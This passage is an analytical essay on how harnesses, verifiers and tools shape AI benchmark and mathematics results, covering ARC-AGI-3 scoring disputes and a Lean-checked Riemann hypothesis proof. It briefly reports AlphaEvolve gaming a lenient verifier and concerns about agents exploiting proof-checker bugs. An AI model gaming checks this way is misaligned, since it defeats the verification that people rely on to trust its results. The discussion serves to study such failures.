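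The two effects can't simply be added together because how much a tool helps depends on the model. A weak model gains little from running tests if it can't understand the errors, and a strong model may gain little from an elaborate search command if it can find the right file anyway. Training can also fit a model to a particular harness. Developers adjust harnesses to models too, and Barbaste and colleagues report that OpenAI sends Codex new prompts and tool settings for each model. Moving a model to a rival's harness removes the benefit of that preparation, so even a careful swap may understate what the model can do.

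The scoring program also affects the score. The Princeton team checked the failures of Opus 4.5 with Claude Code by hand, found that the automatic grader had rejected correct answers, and raised the score from 78 to 95 percent. That 17-point correction was larger than any difference Epoch AI had found between harnesses.

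## Who solves the problem when a program checks the answers?

The faulty grader in the CORE-Bench test ran after the agent had finished, so its mistakes changed only the score. Other systems run a checker while they work, to decide which of the model's answers to keep. In those systems, the checker's mistakes change the final answer, and when the checker chooses correctly, it is harder to tell how much the model contributed.

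### The arithmetic of generate and test

Suppose a model solves a hard problem in 1 percent of its attempts. If the attempts are independent, the chance that at least one of 300 is right is

1 − 0.99³⁰⁰ ≈ 95%

This is pass@k with k = 300. A user benefits only if a verifier can find the right answers, which on average are three of the 300.

Real verifiers make mistakes. Suppose a verifier accepts every right answer but also accepts a fraction f of the wrong ones, and the system returns the first answer it accepts. If the model is right with probability p on each attempt, the chance that the returned answer is right is

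P(right) = p / (p + (1 − p)f)

With p at 1 percent, even a fairly good verifier does badly:

| Share of wrong answers accepted | Chance that the returned answer is right |
|---|---|
| 0% | 100% |
| 0.1% | 91% |
| 1% | 50% |
| 10% | 9% |

The formula does not include the number of attempts, so making more of them doesn't help. A verifier that rejects right answers does less damage. If it never accepts a wrong answer but misses half of the right ones, the chance of success in 300 attempts falls from 95 to 78 percent, and 600 attempts bring it back to 95.

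In *Large Language Monkeys*, Brown, Juravsky and colleagues (2024) measured how much repeated attempts help with and without a good verifier. An open DeepSeek model solved 15.9 percent of a set of SWE-bench problems in one attempt and 56 percent at least once in 250 attempts, with the benchmark's own tests identifying the correct solutions. On mathematics problems with no such tests, a small Llama model wrote at least one right answer to nearly every problem within 10,000 attempts. But when the researchers chose its final answer by majority vote or with a second model that scored the answers, accuracy stayed at around 40 percent.

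In a 2024 study of short programming problems, Stroebl, Kapoor and Narayanan found that lenient verifiers limit what a model can gain from repeated attempts. The tests accepted some wrong programs, and weaker models wrote more of these false passes. As a result, some weak models could never match what a stronger model achieved in one attempt, however many attempts they had.

### From doing the proof to checking it

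Well-known AI systems rely on outside programs to very different degrees. AlphaGeometry, which Google DeepMind published in January 2024, relied on them most. Its deduction engine is a conventional program that applies fixed rules of geometry to a diagram and lists everything that follows. If the list doesn't include the statement to prove, a language model adds something to the diagram, such as the midpoint of a side, and the engine runs again. The engine produces most of the proof, and the model supplies the additions that the engine can't generate.

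DeepMind tested several ways of choosing those additions on 30 olympiad problems:

| Source of the additions | Problems solved |
|---|---|
| None (deduction engine alone) | 14 |
| GPT-4 | 15 |
| Rules written by people | 18 |
| AlphaGeometry's own language model | 25 |

GPT-4 solved none of the problems when it had to write the whole proof itself. The engine was therefore essential, and the specially trained model raised the engine's score by 11 problems. But the additions to the diagram don't have to come from a language model. HAGeo, a 2025 system with its own version of the engine, chose them with hand-written heuristics and solved 28 of the 30 problems.

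The outside program has a smaller role in AlphaProof, another DeepMind system. AlphaProof writes proofs in Lean, a programming language in which a computer can check every step. Its network proposes a next step, Lean applies it and returns what remains to be proved, and a tree search decides which partial proof to extend. DeepMind trained the network by reinforcement learning on about 80 million problems that a language model had translated into Lean.

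At the 2024 International Mathematical Olympiad, AlphaProof solved three problems and AlphaGeometry 2 solved a fourth, for a silver-medal score. People first translated the problems into Lean, and the hardest took the system up to three days. The Decoder describes AlphaProof as a neurosymbolic hybrid, in contrast to the OpenAI model that reached gold level a year later without symbolic tools.

Many problems turned out not to need the step-by-step search. DeepSeek-Prover-V2 (2025) can write a whole Lean proof in one go, and Lean then accepts or rejects it. On miniF2F, a set of contest and textbook problems, it solved 82.4 percent within 32 attempts. Allowing 256 times as many attempts raised this only to 88.9 percent, so most of its success came from how often the model wrote a correct proof. *A Minimal Agent for Automated Theorem Proving* (2026) reports that a simple loop, in which a general-purpose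 model reads Lean's error messages and revises its proof, can compete with far more complex systems.

### Searching with a score

FunSearch and AlphaEvolve, also from DeepMind, use a program to score each candidate instead of accepting or rejecting a proof. In FunSearch, from 2023, people write the scoring program and most of a program that builds a solution, leaving one function blank. A language model writes many versions of that function. The system runs them, keeps the best, and puts some of those into later prompts for the model to improve on.

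FunSearch's best-known result was on the cap set problem, which asks for the largest set of points in a certain grid with no three in a line. The record in eight dimensions was 496 points, and FunSearch found a set of 512. Only 4 of 140 runs found it, but one success was enough because a short program can confirm that no three points are in a line. The scoring program contained no information about how to build such a set.

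AlphaEvolve, from 2025, uses Gemini models to revise much larger programs. It found a way to multiply two 4 × 4 matrices of complex numbers with 48 multiplications, one fewer than a method from 1969. DeepMind tested the system on two tasks, removing one part at a time. The system did worse when every revision started from the same original program instead of an earlier success, and also when it used only a small language model. This suggests that both the evolutionary search and the quality of the model mattered.

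In *Simple Baselines are Competitive with Code Evolution* (2026), Gideoni, Risi and Gal compared evolutionary systems with two much simpler methods. One repeatedly asked a model for programs, and the other also showed the model some of its earlier programs. The simpler methods matched or beat the evolutionary systems at improving mathematical bounds, designing agent harnesses and competing in machine-learning contests. On the mathematical bounds, results depended mainly on how people had set up the problem and what knowledge they had put in the prompt. DeepMind's test shows that AlphaEvolve does worse without its evolutionary part, but a simpler design might still have done as well.

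A scoring program also needs careful design because a search will find its flaws. Terence Tao, one of four mathematicians who tried AlphaEvolve on 67 problems in 2025, describes asking it for polygons in which every corner is equally far from four others. The first verifier treated distances as equal if they differed by only a tiny amount. AlphaEvolve put many of the corners in almost the same place, so the differences were small enough to pass. Tao recommends exact arithmetic where possible. The usual formula for a lenient verifier is too optimistic in such cases because it assumes that wrong answers are accepted by chance, while a search guided by the score moves towards wrong answers that the verifier accepts.

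### Kambhampati's case for outside verifiers

Subbarao Kambhampati, a computer scientist at Arizona State University, argued in 2024 that language models can't plan by themselves but are useful for suggesting plans. In his LLM-Modulo design, a model proposes a plan and outside programs check it. If they find a fault, such as an action that isn't possible at that point, they return a description of it and the model tries again. Any plan that passes is correct if the formal description of the task is accurate.

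With up to 15 rounds of this, GPT-4 solved 82 percent of problems in Blocksworld, a block-stacking puzzle like the one Apple used. When the researchers disguised the same problems by renaming the objects and actions, it solved about 10 percent. The verifier was equally reliable both times, so the drop came from the model, which rarely proposed a correct plan for the disguised problems.

Kambhampati's case also depends on models being bad at checking their own answers. His group tested GPT-4 on graph colouring, which means colouring each point of a network so that no two connected points match. GPT-4 solved 16 percent of these problems in one attempt. When it criticised and revised its own answers, it solved only about 2 percent, because it rejected correct colourings and kept going. With a reliable outside checker, it solved about 40 percent. Sampling again until an answer passed the check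 worked nearly as well as giving the model detailed criticism, so the benefit came mostly from picking out correct answers.

Later models have weakened both parts of the argument. According to the same group, OpenAI's o1-preview solved 97.8 percent of ordinary Blocksworld problems and 52.8 percent of the disguised ones without an outside verifier. In *The 2025 Planning Performance of Frontier Large Language Models*, Corrêa, Pereira and Seipp compared newer models with LAMA, a conventional planner, and found that GPT-5 solved about as many standard problems. Disguising the problems still lowered every model's performance, though less than it had for earlier models. DeepSeekMath-V2's strong results, with a language model as its only judge, also show that training can make models much better at checking.

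Kambhampati can reply that reasoning models learned from verifiers during training, which he describes as compiling the verifier's signal into the generator. That is a fair account of where the ability came from, but the model can now use it without the verifier. LLM-Modulo still offers a guarantee, whereas a user who receives a plan from GPT-5 alone knows only that such plans are usually right.

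### The Riemann hypothesis

On 20 November 2026, Levent Alpöge, a mathematician at Anthropic, released a proof of the Riemann hypothesis that he had found with Claude. The hypothesis dates from 1859 and concerns the zeta function, whose zeros (the inputs at which it equals zero) determine how regularly the prime numbers are spaced. According to the hypothesis, every zero has a real part of 1/2, except for some well-understood ones at −2, −4, −6 and so on. Alpöge published the proof as 17 million lines of Lean, without a conventional paper.

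*Claude and Levent Alpöge Prove the Riemann Hypothesis* (Mowshowitz, 2026) quotes a letter in which Alpöge describes how he and Claude worked. Alpöge had the idea of combining two techniques that worked together in a simplified "toy setting", and he guided Claude to a similar situation in the real problem. From there, he wrote, "Claude far outpaced me near the finish line". His example is the length of a chain of operations called theta lifts. For a sum over the primes up to X, Claude suggested a chain of √X lifts, which is a thousand for primes up to a million. This suggestion was a central mathematical idea.

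The letter's timeline runs from 6 October to 16 November and starts with a result from OpenAI, so another company's model contributed too. *A claimed proof of the Riemann Hypothesis, checked in Lean* (Torres, 2026) summarises a Quanta article in which the mathematician Filippo Nuccio said the argument also draws on most of the number theory of the last 50 years.

mathlib, a shared library of mathematics written in Lean, supplied the foundations. People had already defined the zeta function in it and stated the hypothesis formally, as Loeffler and Stoll describe in *Formalizing zeta and L-functions in Lean* (2025). The formal statement is roughly this: for every complex number s, if ζ(s) = 0, and s is neither 1 nor a negative even integer, then the real part of s is 1/2. The exception for 1 is there because the zeta function has no value at that point, but Lean requires every function to have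 a value everywhere. Details like this are why experts have to vet a formal statement before anyone can trust a proof of it.

mathlib has about two million lines, so the new proof is more than eight times as long as the library it builds on. Alpöge and Claude had to formalise a great deal of mathematics that wasn't there.

Lean checked the result. In *Lean verification of the Riemann Hypothesis* (2026), the Lean and Mathlib communities certified the proof as correct within a day. They confirmed that mathlib's statement of the hypothesis is right, that the code compiles and proves exactly this statement, and that several independent checkers accept it. In *Verification files for the Lean proof of the Riemann Hypothesis*, Sutherland (2026) also compared the mathlib files with the official copies byte for byte, which ruled out a doctored library. Sutherland ran his checks with Claude Code, but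 the programs that accepted the proof were conventional.

The extra checkers mattered because Lean can have bugs too. Lean checks every proof with a small core program called the kernel, and in 2026 AI models found a burst of errors in this and similar programs, as Breitner (2026) recounts in *Riemann con leche*. Some people worried that an AI agent might exploit such an error instead of writing a real proof. Breitner has not seen an agent do this unless someone asked it to, but he built a checker, con-leche, that comes with a formal proof that it can't accept a false proof. Con-leche was among the checkers that accepted Alpöge's proof.

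Rubinstein (2026) reports in *Alpöge/Claude proof of the Generalized Riemann Hypothesis* that an independent kernel checked all 1,484,729 definitions and proved statements that the main theorems depend on. Without any checking, one mistake in every 100,000 would have left about 15 errors in the proof, any of which could have invalidated it. Claude could also have used Lean's error messages to repair steps as it worked, and it is hard to see how anyone could write 17 million lines of correct code without them. Alpöge has not published how often this happened, so outsiders cannot tell how much Lean helped with the search for the proof, beyond the final check.

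### Marcus's reading and a reply

Marcus (2026), in *Levent Alpöge has solved the Riemann Hypothesis with the help of Claude*, calls the result "truly, genuinely amazing" but thinks people have misread it. He argues that AI did not do it alone, and as far as he can tell could not have, because a brilliant mathematician guided the process for months. The work also relied heavily on Lean, which he describes as a special-purpose symbolic AI solving system, and on mathlib. He doubts that the result will carry over to medicine, business or robotics, because few other fields have anything like these tools. He compares it to Deep Blue's chess victory over Garry Kasparov in 1997, which did not generalise to much else.

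He is right about the human guidance. Anthropic had asked Claude to try the Riemann hypothesis in August 2026, and Claude did not succeed, although it improved a related bound. Lean and mathlib were available then too, so they alone can't explain the success in November. But the August attempt doesn't show that Alpöge made the difference either, since OpenAI's result had appeared in the meantime.

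Calling Lean a solving system overstates its role, because a checker certifies a proof without finding it. In principle, someone could use Lean to find the proof by testing every possible file in order of length. Rubinstein also checked a shortened version of the proof, from 25 November, which has 76,000 lines. If each line had 30 characters from an alphabet of 50, the number of possible files of that length would have nearly four million digits, and Alpöge and Claude made it unnecessary to search through them.

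Lean contains some automation, such as the `linarith` command, which can find a proof of an inequality that follows from others by addition and multiplication by constants. Such commands save a lot of routine work, and by a broad definition they are symbolic AI. But they work on individual steps, and nothing in Lean would have suggested theta lifts or how many of them to use. Lean's automation plays a much smaller role than AlphaGeometry's deduction engine, which produced most of each proof.

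The comparison with Deep Blue is weak in a similar way, because Deep Blue only played chess, while Claude is a general-purpose model that people also use to write software. Marcus's point about verification is better. He had already made it in August about ten earlier results from OpenAI. eWeek's *OpenAI’s New Astra Model Made 10 Math Advances* summarises his argument that mathematics offers right-or-wrong feedback and endless practice problems, and most real decisions do not.

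Eliezer Yudkowsky, who has long warned about the dangers of advanced AI, sees nearly the same limit to these methods as Marcus does. Mowshowitz quotes his view that they should extend to "anything you can definitely test". Yudkowsky finds the result alarming because he thinks this includes AI research, while Marcus stresses how much it excludes.

The proof also remains hard for people to learn from. Rubinstein's 265-page guide, written with AI help, reduces the hypothesis to 13 simpler claims but does not yet prove any of them outright. The shortened version partly addresses Marcus's complaint that the proof was 250,000 pages long and "hardly elegant".

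### OpenAI's 722 manuscripts

On 6 October 2026, OpenAI released 722 manuscripts by an unreleased model, with results on 372 open problems in mathematics. Dent (2026) reports in *OpenAI just posted hundreds more results on major math problems* that, according to the company, most came from a single prompt to a single AI agent. OpenAI writes in *Sharing AI progress in mathematics* that a result took on average about three hours of ChatGPT Pro thinking. This is very different from Alpöge's weeks of back-and-forth with Claude, and it weakens any general claim that AI needs an expert's guidance to do original mathematics.

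The single prompts still leave room for selection. *On mass-produced math* (Leech, Fraser and Grietzer, 2026) reports that OpenAI gave the model about 4,000 problems, so the company published results on about 9 percent of them. Someone or something had to separate these from the failures. If that selection had accepted just 1 percent of the roughly 3,600 failures, the published results would have included about 36 wrong solutions.

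Counterexamples are often easy to check, as FunSearch's set of points was, but they make up only 21 percent of the 372 results. The rest need a careful reader or a formal proof. Leech and colleagues found that 42 percent had a complete Lean proof four days after the release, and the Xena Project, a blog about formal mathematics, put the share of papers with checkable code at about 45 percent in November. Retraction Watch reported that OpenAI withdrew three manuscripts within a day because of a sign error, and Leech and colleagues count 14 more that needed repairs. A complete Lean proof would have exposed the sign error, because Lean's kernel would have rejected the faulty step.

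Even the manuscripts with Lean proofs needed a further check, because when Leech and colleagues wrote, nobody had confirmed that the formal statements matched the original problems. They thought there was little room for error in the most striking case, a proof that the zeta function has no zeros with a real part above 7/8. Its formal statement is nine lines long and uses mathlib's own definition of the function. According to OpenAI, this result did not come from the standard procedure, so it doesn't show what one prompt can do.

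We don't know what tools the model had, because OpenAI did not say in its announcement whether the model could run Python, search the literature or call Lean while it worked, and it published the prompts and summaries of the reasoning for only ten results. The Lean proofs don't show that the model could use Lean, because someone could have produced them after the model had found its argument in ordinary language. "Single agent" and "three hours of ChatGPT Pro" describe the number of agents and the amount of computation, so we can't tell from them whether a pure language model or a hybrid system solved the problems.

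Alpöge reported a similar test of Claude Fable on OpenAI's ten earlier results. According to eWeek, the public model reproduced about half of them within 24 hours, given a generic prompt and no internet access. It therefore could not have looked up the answers online, but it may have run code or used Lean on the same machine.

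## Why does one model get several scores on ARC-AGI-3?

ARC-AGI-3 tests how well AI learns unfamiliar games, and its setups are public, unlike the one behind OpenAI's 722 manuscripts. ARC Prize's *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3* still lists twelve official scores for one model, from 17.5 to 99.9 percent. The model played the same games each time, but the runs differed in how much it reasoned before each move and how much of its earlier output the harness kept.

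### Games without instructions

ARC-AGI-3 is the third in a series of tests that François Chollet began in 2019. The high scores that o3 got in 2024 were on the first test. The ARC Prize Foundation, a nonprofit Chollet co-founded, released ARC-AGI-3 in March 2026. The earlier tests gave examples of a rule, but this one puts the player into a small turn-based game without explaining the rules or the goal.

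*ARC-AGI-3* (2026), the foundation's paper on the test, describes games played on a grid of 64 by 64 cells, each in one of 16 colours. Depending on the game, the player can press up to five keys, undo a move or click on a cell. Each game has several levels. The first is an easy tutorial, and later ones combine what the player has learned so far. The designers avoided words, numbers and recognisable pictures so that knowledge from outside the game would be of little use. Ten people tried each game, and the designers considered it for the test only if at least two of the ten finished every level.

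The test has 25 public games and two private sets of 55 games each. ARC Prize tests commercial models on the "semi-private" set, so called because the games pass through the companies' servers and could leak. It reserves the fully private set for its competition.

Scores depend on how many actions the player needs compared with people:

level score = (h / a)²

Here h is the human baseline, roughly the median number of actions among the people who completed the level, and a is the number the model took. If the baseline is 10 actions and the model takes 20, it scores 25 percent on the level. If it takes 100, it scores 1 percent. A model can earn a small bonus for beating the baseline, but its score for a game cannot exceed 100 percent.

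Later levels also count for more. In a game with five levels, a model that finishes the first three at the human pace and then gets stuck scores 40 percent. A model that finishes all five but takes twice as many actions as a human scores 25 percent. A low score can therefore mean the model failed to work out the game or succeeded slowly.

Only moves in the game count as actions. Reasoning costs nothing on this scale, and neither does running code.

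### Why ARC Prize barred custom harnesses

For its official leaderboard, ARC Prize gave every model the same short prompt and no tools. The prompt told the model that it was playing a game, that its goal was to win, and that its whole reply would carry over to the next turn. At launch, Claude Opus 4.6 had the best score, 0.50 percent.

ARC Prize barred custom harnesses because they can contain the knowledge of the people who built them. To show this, it released a harness that gets a perfect score on the public games by replaying moves that people made. A less extreme harness might contain strategies for this kind of game, which would raise the score without making the system better at anything else. ARC Prize wanted to measure how a general system handles a problem that nobody has prepared it for.

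It also hired researchers to build general harnesses around three of the public games, then tested the harnesses on the full public set, which the researchers hadn't seen. With a harness from Duke University, Opus 4.6 went from 0 to 97.1 percent on a version of the game TR87. On another game, BP35, it scored 0 percent with or without the harness.

ARC Prize concludes that a harness's gains on games its designers have seen do not carry over to new ones. But neither TR87 nor BP35 is among the three games the paper lists as ones the researchers worked on. If that list is complete, the harness did carry over to one new game, TR87, and failed completely on another, BP35. This uneven benefit still supports ARC Prize's view that such scores are a poor guide to general ability. Opus 4.6's near-maximum score on TR87 with the harness also shows that the model could read the grid and use the controls.

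But a rule about harnesses can't keep this sort of preparation out of the model's training. ARC Prize suspects that it affected the two earlier tests. In one run, Gemini 3 Deep Think wrote in its reasoning that 3 stood for green and 6 for magenta. ARC puzzles use those colour codes, but the prompt mentioned neither the codes nor the test's name.

### OpenAI's two settings

Scores on ARC-AGI-3 were very low at first. ARC Prize's *Analyzing GPT-5.5 & Opus 4.7 with ARC-AGI-3* reports 0.43 percent for GPT-5.5, and Claude Opus 4.8 later raised the record to about 1.5 percent. OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol then scored 7.8 percent. On 24 July 2026, Anthropic's Claude Opus 5 reached 30.16 percent, according to ARC Prize's *Claude Opus 5* (2026). ARC Prize tested the model only at the "high" reasoning setting because time was short.

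Five days later, OpenAI objected to the way ARC Prize had tested Sol. OpenAI's *How enabling two settings tripled our scores on the ARC-AGI-3 benchmark* (2026) explains that the company had found the low score puzzling, since Sol had solved open problems in mathematics and finished a Pokémon game. Its researchers examined some of the attempts and found two causes in the harness:

- After every move, the harness discarded the model's private reasoning. Sol could still see its past moves and some brief notes, but not the thinking behind them, so it had to work out the game again each turn.
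- Once the conversation passed 175,000 characters, the harness dropped the oldest messages, so Sol also lost its record of early moves.

OpenAI reran the public games with two settings that it uses in ChatGPT and Codex. One keeps the model's reasoning from turn to turn, and the other, compaction, summarises old context instead of cutting it off. Sol's score rose from 13.3 to 38.3 percent, and the model wrote about a sixth as many tokens, partly because it needed less reasoning before each move. OpenAI estimates that the average human tester scored 48 percent. It did not publish a score with only one setting on, so we don't know how much each contributed.

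The Decoder's *OpenAI claims GPT-5.6 Sol beats Opus 5 on ARC-AGI-3* puts Sol's 38.3 percent ahead of the 30.2 percent for Anthropic's Opus 5. But Sol's score comes from the public games, and Opus 5's official score from the semi-private ones. The set of games matters, because in the official harness Sol scored 13.3 percent on the public games and 7.8 percent on the semi-private ones.

ARC Prize has given conflicting accounts of which set is harder. Its paper describes the public games as easier, but its current testing policy describes them as harder. Sol's scores fit the paper's account. So do those of Opus 4.8, which scored 4.9 percent on the public set and 1.4 percent on the semi-private set, according to ARC Prize's *Anthropic Opus 4.8 is new SOTA on ARC-AGI-3*.

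ARC Prize first defended its approach, telling The Decoder that official scores use a standard setup, without any provider's special settings, to keep comparisons fair. But it was unclear whether the setup had treated all providers equally, because ARC Prize may have used an older OpenAI-style interface that lacked features Anthropic's interface already offered.

Chollet then accepted much of OpenAI's case. He said general settings that every customer can use are fair, but harnesses made for the benchmark, or containing knowledge of its format, should stay off limits. He acknowledged that using different settings for different companies creates "a potential parity issue", but thought this acceptable if ARC Prize clearly reports the settings and the cost.

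Chollet's line depends on why someone built a feature, not on what the feature does. He allows a summariser that OpenAI developed for long coding sessions, but he would not allow the same summariser if OpenAI had developed it to win these games. This is a sensible way to decide whether a score is evidence of general ability, but it doesn't settle how much of the work the model did by itself.

The same problem arises with training. The Decoder pointed out that Anthropic developed Opus 5 after the format of ARC-AGI-3 was public, and could have trained it on similar games. On Witness, a private test of interactive puzzle games, Opus 5 did not score significantly differently from Kimi K3 and Claude Fable 5. This doesn't prove that Anthropic trained Opus 5 for the format, but if it did, the official score would reflect that training, even though ARC Prize would reject a harness containing the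 same knowledge.

### Two official harnesses

ARC Prize now reports scores from two harnesses. The Standard harness is the same for every company and lets the model write notes and carry them forward. The Provider Adapter harness uses each company's own features for managing context, which for OpenAI are retained reasoning and compaction. ARC Prize does not enable code execution or web search by default.

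ARC Prize published the first results from both in September 2026. All of these scores for GPT-6 Astra are on the semi-private games:

| Reasoning setting | Standard | Provider Adapter |
|---|---|---|
| None | 35.2% | 96.7% |
| Low | 17.5% | 98.0% |
| Medium | 38.6% | 98.4% |
| High | 54.8% | 99.9% |
| Extra high | 59.3% | 98.4% |
| Max | 62.7% | 98.6% |

The scores people usually quote, 62.7 and 99.9 percent, come from different reasoning settings. The adapter raised the score by 36 points at the maximum setting and by 45 at the high setting. Runs with the adapter also cost less every time, for example about $17,000 instead of $26,000 at the maximum setting.

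With the adapter, Astra at the maximum setting used fewer actions than the human baseline on 96 percent of levels. ARC Prize had expected people to keep needing fewer actions than AI even after AI could finish the games.

TNW's *OpenAI’s AGI number came from a harness, not the model* points out that Astra's 99.9 percent came from the adapter and GPT-5.6 Sol's 7.8 percent from the standard harness. Many people, including TNW, had compared the two scores, which suggests an enormous jump between the models. In the standard harness, the best score for Astra, the newer model, was 62.7 percent, about 55 points above Sol's, so TNW's headline goes too far in giving the harness all the credit.

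By December, several companies' models scored close to the maximum when run with the companies' own adapters. *ARC Prize 2026* (Faisal, 2026) gives standard and adapter scores for GPT-6.2 Astra and Gemini 4 Argon, but only a standard score for Claude Fable 5.2. ARC Prize's *Results* lists Fable 5.2 at 97.72 percent. This is presumably its adapter score, because the page's figures for the GPT and Gemini models match their adapter scores.

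| Model | Standard | Provider Adapter |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Fable 5.2 | 81.2% | 97.7% |
| GPT-6.2 Astra | 70.3% | 100% |
| Gemini 4 Argon | 49.8% | 97.5% |

Fable 5.2 scores highest in the standard harness, while GPT-6.2 Astra scores highest with adapters. The three models' scores span 31 points in the standard harness but only 2.5 with adapters. This may mean that all three can learn the games, and that their scores in the standard harness differ mostly because some keep better notes. The adapter scores are too close to the maximum to show whether one model learns better than the others.

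### Which setup tested the purer model?

The standard harness deletes text that the model generated, so it does not test the model alone, even though it has no tools or features from the model's developer. The original harness removed the model's reasoning before the next turn, so each token depended on all the tokens before it only within a turn.

If a pure language model must work without an outside program rewriting its context, a run in the plain harness doesn't qualify, because the harness deletes the model's earlier reasoning. Keeping the reasoning leaves the model's output intact and makes the run more like a single stream of text. OpenAI also trained its models to work with their earlier reasoning in view, so they have had less practice working without it.

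Compaction is harder to defend as pure, because it replaces what the model wrote with a summary. But cutting the oldest messages also changes the context, and a step like these is unavoidable once a game outgrows the context window. The purest test would keep everything in games short enough to fit, but OpenAI's experiment doesn't isolate that case.

Astra's standard scores are weak evidence that deleting reasoning does harm. Astra scored 35.2 percent with reasoning turned off, twice the 17.5 percent it scored at the low setting. With reasoning off, any working has to go into the visible reply, where it can remain as notes. At the low setting, some of it probably goes into private reasoning that the harness then discards. ARC Prize doesn't offer this explanation, and its policy is to run each test only once, so the dip could be partly chance. But there was no similar dip with the adapter,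 as we would expect if lost reasoning were the cause.

ARC Prize still has good reasons to report standard scores. They measure what a model can do when it has to decide for itself what to write down, and ARC Prize believes that a future general intelligence should manage under those conditions. Testers can also see the model's notes but not the reasoning that OpenAI's adapter preserves, so outsiders have to trust that this reasoning contains only what the model wrote. The launch paper acknowledges that a company could similarly run its own tools behind the interface without the testers knowing.

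However, the comparison with people supports using the adapter. ARC Prize aims to give humans and AI the same test. Human testers had no scratch pad but could remember their thinking from the previous move. The standard harness gives the model a scratch pad and removes its earlier reasoning.

### Writing a program of the game

Neither official harness lets the model run code. Many of the best unofficial systems rely on it, and they typically work like this:

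1. The model makes a few moves, and the harness saves every frame.
2. The model writes a program that takes a frame and an action and predicts the next frame.
3. The harness runs the program on all the saved moves. If a prediction is wrong, the model revises the rules.
4. When the program reproduces the whole record, the system uses it to search for a short sequence of moves that wins.
5. The agent plays those moves in the real game.

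The search can be huge without affecting the score, because a program can run it in the copy without using any actions in the real game. With five keys, there are about 9.8 million possible sequences of ten moves for it to try. The model still has to guess the rules, which is what the test was meant to measure, while Python checks each guess and does the planning.

ARC Prize's *ARC-AGI Community Leaderboard* lists many of these systems. The scores below are self-reported and come from the 25 public games, so they aren't comparable with the official ones:

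| System | How it works | Score |
|---|---|---|
| Tycho | Can ask a second agent to build a tested program of the game | 100% |
| Retrodict | Checks proposed rules against the recorded history before it moves | 99.9% |
| baseline1 | Writes and verifies a Python model, then plans with it | 99.0% |
| NOOA, from Nvidia | Builds reusable Python helpers and saves what it learns | 85.1% |
| OPINE-World | One agent plays while another rewrites and attacks the program | 78.4% |
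| OpenClaw | A general assistant with memory and code execution | 5.2% |

OpenClaw's result suggests that access to code isn't enough, but the leaderboard doesn't list the model behind each entry. ARC Prize submitted OpenClaw in May and the others are from July, when much better models were available. The differences between these systems may therefore come from the models as much as from the harnesses. The designers could also study the public games while they worked, which is why ARC Prize never uses those games for official scores.

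A program that matches the record can still be wrong about anything the player hasn't met yet. ARC Prize also watched Astra play in PRO-LONG, a harness that let it run code. For example, in a maze with guards, Astra first wrote a program for finding its way around. It then needed another for combat, a third for patrolling guards, and a script to compare its predictions with what it saw. ARC Prize treats PRO-LONG results as the joint performance of a model and its tools, and gives no overall score for them.

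Astra did something similar without running code. In the standard harness, it invented a compact notation for its notes, such as "extend8 to3; retract10 to2" for a planned series of changes to two coloured mechanisms. These notes are also a symbolic model of the game, but the network has to work through them in text, like doing long multiplication on paper instead of calling Python. Astra scored 99.9 percent with no code tools from ARC Prize, so it evidently didn't need an interpreter to master games of this size.

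Code seems more useful to smaller models, which dominate ARC Prize's annual competition because entries must run offline on limited hardware. *No Silver Bullets for Top-Ranked ARC-AGI-2 & 3 Agents* (Frieder, 2026) describes a system that runs a compressed open model inside OpenAI's Codex harness on a single graphics card. The system tests ideas about the rules with short sequences of moves, then saves confirmed rules, rejected ideas and reusable scripts in files that remain available after the context window fills. Its best entry scored 75.56 on the competition's public leaderboard, far above the 30.16 percent that Opus 5 scored in July without code, though on different games. Frieder credits the result to many design and training choices together and does not report how much the scripts added.

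According to Faisal, Tufa Labs won the ARC-AGI-3 competition with 72.56 percent. It had earlier won a milestone prize with an agent called The Duck. The Duck also wrote code, and it deleted its oldest messages as the game went on, much as ARC Prize's original harness did. The team told ARC Prize that its gains came from better base models and from letting the model see images, and that hand-crafted tools made the results worse.

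## Where could a line between model and system be drawn?

The Duck's score came from a base model, the code it wrote, a rule for deleting old messages, and a team's decisions about what to leave out. To work out how much of such a score is due to the model, we have to decide which parts count as the model.

### The weights and everything else

In *Talking About Large Language Models* (2022), the Imperial College London computer scientist Murray Shanahan defines the "bare-bones" language model as the network's architecture and its trained weights. By this definition, ChatGPT is an application that contains a language model, although people call both "language models".

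Shanahan's example is BOT, an imaginary program that correctly answers that Burundi is south of Rwanda. The bare model might not follow a question with an answer, so BOT's designers put hidden text before the question. This text introduces a conversation with a knowledgeable AI agent and gives a few sample exchanges. Shanahan argues that it makes no sense to credit the bare model with beliefs about Rwanda, because it only represents which words tend to follow which. He thinks it at least makes sense to ask whether the whole system has beliefs, though he doesn't think a system as simple as BOT does.

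A boundary around the weights alone is clear, but it is too narrow for most arguments about AI capability. Weights do nothing until another program samples from them, so a bare model cannot answer a question by itself. A plain chat window and a coding agent with a hundred tools are both systems in Shanahan's sense, so this boundary does not distinguish between them.

*Still "Talking About Large Language Models"* (Shanahan, 2024) describes a finer hierarchy of systems. It starts with the bare model and a simple chatbot, then adds image input, actions such as fetching web pages or running Python, and finally a real or virtual body. The word "belief" needs fewer caveats at each step, because the system can do more to find out whether something is true. A simple chatbot, for example, can't check whether a particular pot is full of water.

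He wrote this note partly because readers had taken his first paper to mean that language models are *just* next-token predictors. In *LLMs are Not Just Next Token Predictors*, the philosophers Grzankowski, Downes and Forber (2024) cite him as a source of that view and give two arguments against it.

Their first argument is that a thing's function can change. Play-Doh began as a wallpaper cleaner but became a toy when its manufacturer redesigned it after children started playing with it. Grzankowski and colleagues say WD-40 is still only a water displacer, even though many people use it as a lubricant, because its makers designed it to displace water and have changed the basic product little since. They think language models are like Play-Doh, because developers train them further to answer questions and give advice.

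Shanahan had already considered later training and thought it changed little. In his view, a fine-tuned model still represents a distribution over text, slightly skewed towards what its raters like. He imagines raters training a network from scratch by rewarding it when its random strings of tokens happen to contain something meaningful. After an extremely long time, the network would have abilities like those of an ordinary language model. He concludes that the finished model matters more than the process that produced it.

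Shanahan's view is stronger for claims about capability. Two identical weight files give the same probabilities for every prompt, whatever their histories, so no test of their answers could tell them apart. Even the WD-40 example supports him, since the three philosophers agree that WD-40 is good at lubricating, so a thing's official function evidently doesn't determine what it can do.

Their other argument is stronger. Suppose one model can tell you who pitched no-hitters in the 1970s but not how to whisk an egg, and another model can do the reverse. Both predict the next token, so next-token prediction can't explain the difference. GPT-2 and Claude also both predict the next token, but only Claude has helped to prove the Riemann hypothesis. To explain that, we need to know what each network learned. Shanahan can accept this, and he now says he should have written that many tasks can be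 "cast as" next-token prediction, instead of "reduced to" it.

### Four criteria and five cases

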